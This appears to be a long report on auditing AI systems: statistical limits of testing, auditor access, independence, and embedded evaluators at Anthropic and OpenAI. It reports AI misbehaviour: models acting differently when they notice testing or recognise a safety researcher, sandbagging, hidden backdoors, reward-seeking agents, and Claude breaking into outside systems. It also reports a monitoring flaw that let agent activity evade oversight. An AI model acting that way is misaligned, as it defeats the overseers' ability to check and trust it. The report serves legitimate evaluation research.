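Who conducts an audit also affects which harms it finds. Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic papers on audits from 2018 to 2022 and compared them with the work of journalists, civil society groups, governments, law firms and consultancies. Academics mostly tested products, models or datasets for bias and errors, and seldom involved the people affected or demanded a particular change. The word "accountability" appeared in 14 percent of the academic abstracts about products and 9 percent of those about datasets.

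Journalists often start from a tip, so someone affected has already helped to find the harm. They also build their own tools. The Markup, a technology news outlet, asked volunteers to share data from their Facebook accounts and used it to investigate discriminatory advertising. Journalists' audits helped bring about a settlement that required Facebook to stop using a targeting tool for housing advertisements. They also helped end the use of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients when allocating liver transplants.

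Civil society groups use the widest range of methods, including interviews with refugees and forensic examination of phones, and often go to court. The American Civil Liberties Union won an order stopping algorithmic welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. The effects of consultancies are mostly unclear, partly because they publish little of their client work.

Birhane and colleagues judge that journalists' audits had the most impact. The comparison is somewhat biased toward journalists, because the researchers searched academic conferences systematically but chose two of the most prominent news outlets, ProPublica and The Markup. Investigations that found nothing, or that everyone ignored, would not show up in this sample. Academic work can also take years to have an effect, as *Gender Shades* did. Still, the journalists' audits are good evidence that auditors with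 no access to a company's code can find serious harms by starting with the people who experience them.

### Would broader audits reach further?

Supporters of broader audits can reply that most of these failures come from looking only at the model. Birhane and colleagues use the term "ecosystem audit" for a study of the communities and workplaces around a system. In one, researchers examined child welfare algorithms by holding workshops with front-line workers and affected families. An audit like that can show whether staff defer to a score, which no test of the algorithm would reveal. But ecosystem audits are rare, and their review counted only 15 among its academic papers.

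*Whose Knowledge Counts?* cites several studies in which users found problems that expert auditors had missed. The studies don't show how often this happens or how many problems the users themselves missed.

*Queering the Audits* (2026) shows how weak the evidence that audits miss harms can be. Sixteen people, all recruited at one conference, spent 30 minutes in groups looking for harms to queer communities in case studies inspired by existing AI systems. The participants found harms, but the researchers did not run a conventional audit of the same systems, so they could not show that one would have missed any of them. The researchers present the work as a proof of concept.

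A direct comparison of the harms that experts and users find would be fairly easy to run, and could give a rough estimate of how many harms both groups missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations. Suppose experts find 20 harms in a system and users find 15, with five on both lists. The users found a quarter of the harms that the experts found. If they also found a quarter of all the harms, the total would be 60. The two groups together found 30, so they would have missed another 30. The true total would probably be higher, because both groups are likely to notice the obvious harms and miss the subtle ones.

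*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* observes that methods that ask users about harm mostly find harms that people experience as unpleasant. These methods may miss overreliance on a flattering chatbot, because the user may be very happy with the chatbot.

Audits of whole organisations can also cover more harms by checking whether a company studies its product's effects and responds to complaints. But when auditors assessed the broadest risks in the European platform audits, they mostly checked paperwork, which is a reason for caution about this approach. Broader audits therefore seem most promising for harms that arise in use and harms nobody has reported. For slow, collective harms, Birhane and colleagues call ecosystem audits an encouraging first step, but expect that campaigners will also need moral or rights-based arguments.

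### Audit-washing

The harms an audit misses matter more when people take a good result as proof that the system is harmless. Companies encourage this mistake through audit-washing, as some did with their New York hiring audits. The German Marshall Fund compares the practice to greenwashing, in which a company gains, by taking trivial steps, a reputation for protecting the environment.

An audit can miss harms when the company sets its own standard. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain outside assessments, which check the company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google several times during the period it covered, including in cases suggesting that the company had broken federal wiretapping law.

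Companies can also narrow an audit's scope. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and decided what the audit would cover. Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings, according to Birhane and colleagues. HireVue stopped analysing candidates' faces, but only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. Better tools don't stop companies from narrowing the scope. *Audit Me If You Can* warns that companies could use its own method to test only the measures on which they do well.

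*Fairness Audits as Theater* goes further, arguing that fairness audits in general work this way because a finished audit gives the company a legal defence and makes regulators less likely to investigate. That is too sweeping, since *Gender Shades* and the journalists' investigations led to real changes. The argument applies best to audits that a company commissions, limits and publicises itself.

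Audit-washing can also happen without dishonesty. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA samples that may contain material from several people. It finds that the design of an auditing standard can contribute to audit-washing, because an audit can arguably comply with the standard without achieving what the standard's creators intended. A defence lawyer told that an audit met the standard would still need to ask what the auditors had tested.

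## How much can testing establish about a model?

An auditor can prove that a fault exists by finding it, but finding nothing proves much less, even with the right standard and a well-designed test. How much it proves depends on how many tests the auditor ran, what the auditor could see, and whether the model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use.

### What a clean run of tests proves

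Suppose a model has some fixed chance *p* of failing each time someone asks it for help with a fraud. If the tests are independent of one another, the chance that it passes all of *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who has seen *n* clean tests can then ask how large *p* could be before such a run becomes implausible. By convention, statisticians often draw the line at a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

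Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model passes all *n* tests, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is one failure in 1,000. A model that failed at that rate would have a 5 percent chance of passing all 3,000 tests, and if people used it ten million times a day, it would fail 10,000 times a day.

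The true failure rate may be far lower than the bound, or even zero, but the tests alone can't establish that. To bring the bound down to one in a million, an auditor would need three million tests without a failure, and the model could still fail ten times a day. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound to about one in 630. Fixing that failure and running the same tests again can't restore the old bound, because the developer now knows what is in them, so the auditor needs new tests.

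How much this matters depends on how serious the harm is and how often the tested situation arises. Ten thousand rude answers a day would be a nuisance, while a single set of working instructions for a biological weapon could be a disaster. If one use in 100,000 is a request for help with a fraud (an invented figure), ten million uses a day would include 100 such requests, and a failure rate of one in 1,000 would produce about one failure every ten days. For rare kinds of request, a few thousand tests can be quite reassuring.

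### When the tests differ from real use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of the uses that matter. Auditors seldom have such a sample, partly because people's conversations with AI are private, and the differences between the tests and those uses usually make the bound too optimistic.

The tests may be less varied than they look. If an auditor writes 30 questions and rephrases each of them 100 times, the model will probably treat the versions of a question much alike. In the worst case, the auditor has in effect run 30 tests instead of 3,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is one in ten.

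An auditor may also have left out a whole category of use. Suppose 1 percent of conversations last for hours and every test was short. The clean tests then provide almost no evidence about those long conversations, of which there are 100,000 a day. If one in ten of them went wrong, there would again be 10,000 failures a day, and the auditor could run a million more short tests without finding any.

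Some users also try to make the model fail. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who automates 5,000 independent attempts has a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Auditors can attack the model themselves, which finds more faults than random testing. They then learn how hard the model is to break, but they can't tell from these attacks how often it fails in ordinary use.

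In 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, but its first search was incomplete. That search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access, and it found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had access, and one of those contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed the gap while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

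Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is much better evidence than the first search provided, although the search would have missed any incident in a transcript the scan didn't flag.

### How much access does an auditor need?

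More tests are of little use against a fault that ordinary inputs never trigger. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors therefore need to see more than a model's answers. They distinguish several kinds of access:

- **Black-box access** lets an auditor send the model inputs and study the outputs.
- **Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each word it wrote.
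- **White-box access** covers the whole model. The auditor can read its weights, record its activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and train it further.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers the material around the model, such as its code, training data and documentation, and the results of the company's own tests.

Their main objection to black-box testing is that a model has too many possible inputs to try them all. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. If the trigger were a single six-digit number, an auditor trying numbers at random would need about three million attempts to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

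Black-box auditors can't examine the parts of a system separately, so they may not notice when it passes their tests only because of a filter. A developer who knows what the tests contain can also adjust the model's answers to those cases without correcting the underlying flaw.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use this to search for harmful inputs instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model further, which can bring out abilities it doesn't normally display. With outside-the-box access, an auditor may be able to trace a problem to the training data or to a decision the developers made. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes an auditing game that provides some evidence that greater access helps. Researchers gave a model a hidden objective, and a team with access to its weights and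 training data discovered it, while a team that could only query the model did not.

Companies worry that auditors with this much access could leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run any analysis they like on the company's own systems without being able to copy the weights.

When their paper appeared, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had worked with only black-box access and limited documentation. Auditors have since received more information. For its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. But METR relied mainly on what the company told it. It ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days, in which it queried the model and could see its reasoning.

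### An experiment on access

Some companies dispute that auditors need to examine a system's internals. Casper and colleagues note that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code. Google has an obvious interest in this view, but it could still be right about some audits.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in November 2026, Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho tested when access matters. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could see, how many of the model's responses it received, and how large the probe was, their measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

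In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. Each classifier sorted cases into two categories.

In the manipulation task, the probe had to detect a developer who cheated by sometimes answering the auditor's question about one case with the model's response to a similar one. For example, a vendor might answer a question about an older applicant with the result for a younger one. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers for this task.

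The third task was to tell whether a language model was lying. It used four models with published weights, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from a collection in which the model was sometimes instructed to deceive the user.

In the table of results, the score for the second and third tasks is the chance that a probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

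| Task | More access to the model | More data | A larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, for moderately large probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detecting manipulated responses | Average score rises from about 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps beyond the smallest probes |
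| Detecting lies | Score rises by 0.13 with the first internal layer, and by 0.01 or less with each further layer | Score rises by about 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them | Score rises by at most 0.035 with the most data |

Access mattered least for the fairness gap because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone, given enough of them. If an auditor compares selection rates using 50 decisions from each group, and the model selects about half of each, the estimated gap will have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. With 5,000 decisions from each group, the standard error falls to 1 point. Google's argument therefore has some merit for this kind of audit, since someone auditing a New York hiring tool would probably learn more from extra applicants' records than from the tool's code.

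When the probe for manipulation was given only the model's yes-or-no decision, it did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power it had, because a decision copied from a similar case looks just as plausible as a genuine one. A developer would find it much harder to fake all the internal calculations that led to the decision.

Lie detection fell in between. A probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. On average, extra data made up for most of the missing access, but not all of it. The exception was Mistral, the smallest of the four language models, for which extra data could make up for the missing layers.

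These results suggest that an auditor negotiating with a company could give up access in return for more data when measuring a fairness gap, but should not do so if they suspect the company of cheating.

The probes did badly on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On lies in which a model under pressure gave a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More data often made the probes perform worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise signs that the model was under instructions to lie, which wouldn't help detect unprompted lies. An auditor looking for unprompted deception would face the harder problem, which access to the internal layers did not solve.

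The experiments don't settle the dispute over white-box access. The classifiers took only five inputs each, and other kinds of probe might have done better with the same resources. The researchers also didn't let their auditors retrain the model or see its training data, two of the main things that Casper and colleagues want deeper access for.

### Models that respond to who is asking

Even an auditor with full access could reach the wrong conclusion if the model behaves differently during the audit. This can happen if the model changes its behaviour according to who seems to be using it. *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published in August 2026 by Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tested whether models do this.

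Researchers gave Claude 280 user identities, in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. The model saw the person's email address and a short note with their name and background, much as it might when helping a real user write code. The tasks had nothing to do with the user. In one, Claude chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and then stated how confident it was that it would really act that way. It also estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded other answers, and handled requests that were close to harmful.

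The average differences were small but too consistent to be due to chance. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident about its own behaviour than with ordinary people, and it graded answers slightly more harshly. Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, its confidence about its own behaviour fell by 5 points. It was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Askell, and 14 points more likely when they came from the linguist Emily Bender.

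The effect extended beyond Claude. Of 24 models from six families, 22 were less confident about their own behaviour with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. The researchers had picked Askell because of her large effect on Claude, so her results don't represent the effect of a typical researcher. Much of the study measured models' predictions about themselves, which may differ from what they would do.

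An auditor who reads a model's reasoning may not catch this, because only about 1 percent of the transcripts in the main experiments mentioned the user's identity. Of the 24 models, older ones mentioned it more often. Several of the newest almost never did, although their behaviour still changed.

An auditor always has to infer how a model will behave in use from how it behaved in a test. That inference is safe only if the differences between the two settings don't affect the model's behaviour. Many safety tests use invented people and companies, so they may miss behaviour that depends on a real person's identity. Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in the cases they examined, but a model that can recognise a safety researcher could in principle behave better for one.

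A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In Anthropic's automated behaviour tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI judge concluded from the model's internal activity that this awareness had influenced a real choice in 43 percent of the transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how large the influence was, or even whether it made the model look better or worse.

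It isn't obvious how a model's behaviour will change when it is told that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on one task that tempted the model to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when a line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark of its behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1. The pseudonymous researcher describes the work as very tentative, since it took only a couple of days.

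Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found the opposite pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects, so models may have failed some tests because they guessed the purpose wrongly.

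Running more tests doesn't correct for this. If a model failed five times as often in use as in tests, roughly the ratio in the Fable experiment, then after 3,000 clean tests it could still fail as often as once in 200 uses, rather than once in 1,000. At ten million uses a day, that would be up to 50,000 failures. Auditors usually don't know the ratio and need evidence from real use to estimate it. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and use directly.

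### Can a test show what a model cannot do?

In *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argue that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. A working cyberattack written during a test shows that the model can write one, but a failure shows only that the testers couldn't get it to succeed with the prompts, tools and time they had. Someone else may later find a better prompt or train the model further. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

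Recent work mostly supports them. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a small set of tasks chosen to provide a quick upper bound, including 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before. METR concluded that it could not set an upper bound with this set, which would have needed more and harder tasks.

The test was too easy, which is a more ordinary problem than the one Barnett and Thiergart describe. If Mythos 5 had failed most of the tasks, METR would have had a rough upper bound on its abilities, provided that the model was trying and that nobody would soon get much better performance from it. Barnett and Thiergart's claim is therefore right if an upper bound has to be proven, but too strong if a reasonable judgement is enough. METR did judge that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate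 frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But it based this partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic, and could not have reached that judgement from the tests alone.

Better access doesn't remove the need for judgement. In the autumn METR had extensive private data from Anthropic when it assessed how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence it saw but could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure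 how to combine it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's case for low risk

Anyone deciding whether a frontier developer's models are safe enough faces the difficulties with sampling, access and validity. In August 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which its models pursue aims the company did not intend, was low. METR reviewed the argument in October.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that the misalignment the company already knows about is unlikely to do much harm. It also considers severe, unnoticed misalignment across all of a model's behaviour very unlikely. If a model is misaligned only in certain situations, Anthropic expects its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent a catastrophe in most cases. The company lists several ways it could be wrong, including that its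 models may have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It put less weight on the safeguards and on the training meant to give the models good aims, although these were important parts of Anthropic's case.

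The reviewers could not rule out that the models were misaligned, and they called the report "far from adequate" for doing so confidently. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples the company had left out of the public version. In March, METR (2026) had already warned that evaluation awareness might weaken the company's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

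METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, with much less access than the higher AI Assurance Levels would require. A deeper audit might have settled some of these doubts, but it might also have found new problems.

METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its agreement. If a model is safe because it has good aims, a more capable model with the same aims may be safe too. But if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion may not hold for the next model. Auditors would then need to show that the new model also lacks the dangerous abilities, and METR could not establish that kind of upper bound on Mythos 5's abilities by testing.

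METR's doubt about detection also affects how much weight the reassuring findings deserve. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10 percent chance of being seriously misaligned, and that a company's assessment clears 90 percent of models that are not. A favourable result lowers the chance of misalignment to about 7 percent if the assessment also clears 60 percent of misaligned models, but to about 0.6 percent if it clears only 5 percent of them. METR did not estimate these rates, but anyone who shares its doubts should treat Anthropic's assessment as closer to the less reliable kind, and should re-examine the case for low risk whenever the models become more capable.

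## Can auditors be independent and competent enough?

METR published its doubts about Anthropic's risk report, but it worked from material that Anthropic chose to share, and Anthropic decides whether to invite it back. Many auditors depend even more on their clients, because those clients also select and pay them. Experience in other industries suggests that this arrangement can ruin an audit and that changing it helps. Frontier AI poses a further difficulty because few people are able to audit it.

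### When the client chooses and pays

An auditor who wants the same contract next year has a reason to overlook faults, even if the client never makes a threat. A client can also try several auditors privately and publish only the result it likes. For example, if five honest auditors each have a 20 percent chance (an invented figure) of wrongly passing an unsafe system, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent.

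On January 25, 2019, a dam holding waste from an iron mine collapsed near Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 270 people. TÜV SÜD, a German certification firm working for the mine's owner, Vale, had declared the dam stable four months earlier. According to Brazilian prosecutors, Vale had turned to TÜV SÜD after another engineering firm, Tractebel, refused to sign a stability declaration. Before the certification, a TÜV SÜD engineer wrote in an email that the dam might not pass and that he expected Vale to press the firm to sign anyway. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse. The firm's engineers seem to have known enough to refuse, so a better test would probably not have prevented the certification.

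Companies choose and pay their inspectors in some industries but not others. *Outsider Oversight* compares American audit systems and finds that private firms check children's toys while public agencies inspect nursing homes, and that the inspected business usually pays only when the inspector is private. But public agencies are short of staff, so they tend to inspect only after a complaint or a sign of high risk.

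### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year randomised experiment there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the state's pollution regulator, they changed the rules for about half of 473 plants:

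- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was higher than the usual market rate.
- Separate technical teams returned to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading complied.

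The plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. If pollution levels follow a bell curve, that would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The improvement is modest, but the state achieved it without tightening limits or raising penalties. Because the experiment introduced the main changes together, it can't show how much assigning auditors at random would have achieved alone.

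### What carries over to AI

AI auditors face almost the same incentives as Gujarat's auditors did before the experiment. New York, Illinois and the EU's platform law all let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. California's SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor that reports problems can still lose next year's contract. The ASSURE Act would come closer to the Gujarat reform, because the state would assign the evaluators.

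Repeat checks are harder to copy for some AI audits. In Gujarat, a second team could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Someone could check a New York hiring audit in much the same way, by recalculating the impact ratios from the original records. But no second team can measure whether a frontier model is misaligned, so a government can't tell whether the first team was right or pay it for accuracy.

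Random assignment also requires enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had enough to cover hundreds of plants. If only two organisations can assess a certain risk in a frontier model, choosing between them at random achieves little, and a conflict of interest may disqualify one of them.

Gujarat's regulator could shut down plants for serious violations, so the plants had a reason to care about honest readings. If nobody can penalise AI companies for bad results, the same reform might make AI audits truthful without changing how the companies behave.

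A city could adopt most of the Gujarat design for hiring tools now. It could collect the fees, assign auditors from a list and have another auditor recalculate one report in five. It could also introduce the change for half of employers first and measure the effect, which would not be possible with only five frontier developers.

### Auditors inside the company

Frontier developers have so far chosen a different reform, which gives auditors more access but still lets the company set most of the terms. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded assessments. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) promises a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei also wants governments to require this of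 other frontier companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company started giving METR such access in October.

METR's pilot in March shows what an insider can find. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, changing one setting made the software mislabel an agent's activity, and that activity then bypassed the monitoring. METR considered the flaw very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

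That paper, from the research organisation GovAI and several co-authors elsewhere, is the most detailed design for such assessments. It recommends that evaluators:

- stay continuously, because a company's systems change within weeks;
- get the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and an explanation whenever the company refuses a request;
- examine at least how the company monitors its internal agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned;
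- publish a detailed report at least every quarter, with control over its wording.

The idea has precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and federal bank examiners work full-time inside American banks with more than $500 billion in assets. But those inspectors work for the government, and the nuclear plant can't end the arrangement.

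Auditors who work alongside the people they inspect can also become reluctant to criticise them. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, calls Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He expects auditors with a badge and a desk to go to Friday drinks and befriend the staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who directs a consultancy, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

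Banking offers some evidence for this worry. In 2009 a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by finance professor David Beim, found that the New York Fed's supervisors had become too deferential to the banks they oversaw. But Chiodo insists that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. An auditor who talks to employees every day will learn more but will probably also grow fonder of them.

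*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests managing this by rotating evaluators between companies and having colleagues who have never worked on site review their findings. It also suggests that evaluators wait before taking a job with the developer or a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they supervised. These precautions seem sensible, though rotation requires spare evaluators and a waiting period makes recruitment harder.

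Chiodo and Edwards also object to Anthropic's right to redact reports. Under Amodei's terms, the company may remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that starts by reserving the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects commercial and political interests to influence the redactions.

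Chiodo's position is too strict, because a public report shouldn't include details that would help an attacker. The harder problem is that an AI company could call almost anything inside it "proprietary". The GovAI paper proposes that evaluators state whether a redaction affects their conclusions, which would at least warn the reader. Letting a government official read the unredacted report would be a stronger protection, since the official could check whether the company had hidden a bad finding.

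The paper also mentions a worse option, exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication. The developer could then keep a bad result private, as some clients did with their New York hiring audits.

### Terms set by the audited company

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much depends on these terms. In July and August 2026, OpenAI let staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices to study how its agents had behaved. OpenAI and the investigators initially planned two days on site. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that OpenAI agreed to two further visits so the investigators could settle questions and address weaknesses in drafts of their report. The investigators had six days on site in total.

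The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The records were so extensive that the small team had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators also had to ask OpenAI for a fuller set of transcripts because they found the first one inadequate.

The investigation was still useful. It found that one of the models' main motivations was a drive to understand how the software scored their work, and Amodei cites the incident as one of two things that convinced him the industry should slow down. OpenAI seems to have been fairly accommodating, but a less cooperative company could have ended the work after two days, and outsiders would have had little way of knowing what the investigators had missed.

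In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The company announced its first four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought the arrangements fell far short of the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

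Two of the assessors have published their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. If the team is approached by an employee OpenAI hasn't approved, it must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a further restriction, that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee who wanted to warn the public through Apollo about a problem that left no written trace would therefore need OpenAI's agreement.

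Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) openly describes the pilot's limits. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, with access that Transluce does not consider "employee-like". OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This is a serious restriction because many of the arguments for embedded assessments concern internal models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

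Both assessors kept the right to explain publicly how the restrictions affected their work, and Transluce will list the requests that OpenAI refused. Without these disclosures, a reader can't tell whether an auditor found nothing or wasn't allowed to look. OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

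OpenAI has also tried to influence the standards. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for assessors. One principle gives a company time to fix a fault before the assessor publishes it. A short delay is normal when a fault could help attackers, but if the company can extend it, the delay becomes another way to hide unfavorable findings.

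### A standard for independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, has proposed its own rules in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories. Under these rules, frontier companies may not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or offer any reward that depends on the findings. The Forum also asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.

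One of the evaluators Anthropic chose is Accenture, a consultancy. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group to sell Anthropic's AI to large firms. Accenture may still do careful work, but it is hard to see how this arrangement could meet the forum's condition about other business.

AEF-1 sets the forum's minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and includes a disclosure checklist. An evaluator must report potential conflicts of interest, and the company may not control it organisationally or financially. Transluce will use AEF-1 to report the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

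*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard has large gaps. On the checklist, evaluators report whether they work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month, or who expects a job offer from it next month, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually also ask about the recent past, which for *PNAS* means the previous 48 months.

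Bak-Coleman's best example involves METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. METR's own report, which Bak-Coleman cites, disclosed the talks even though the checklist didn't require it. METR deserves credit for that, but the checklist is inadequate because a less scrupulous evaluator could have kept quiet and still completed it correctly.

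He also objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly prevent a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't bar the assessment. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Goodfire also has ties to OpenAI. According to press reports that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes it look more like a contractor than an auditor.

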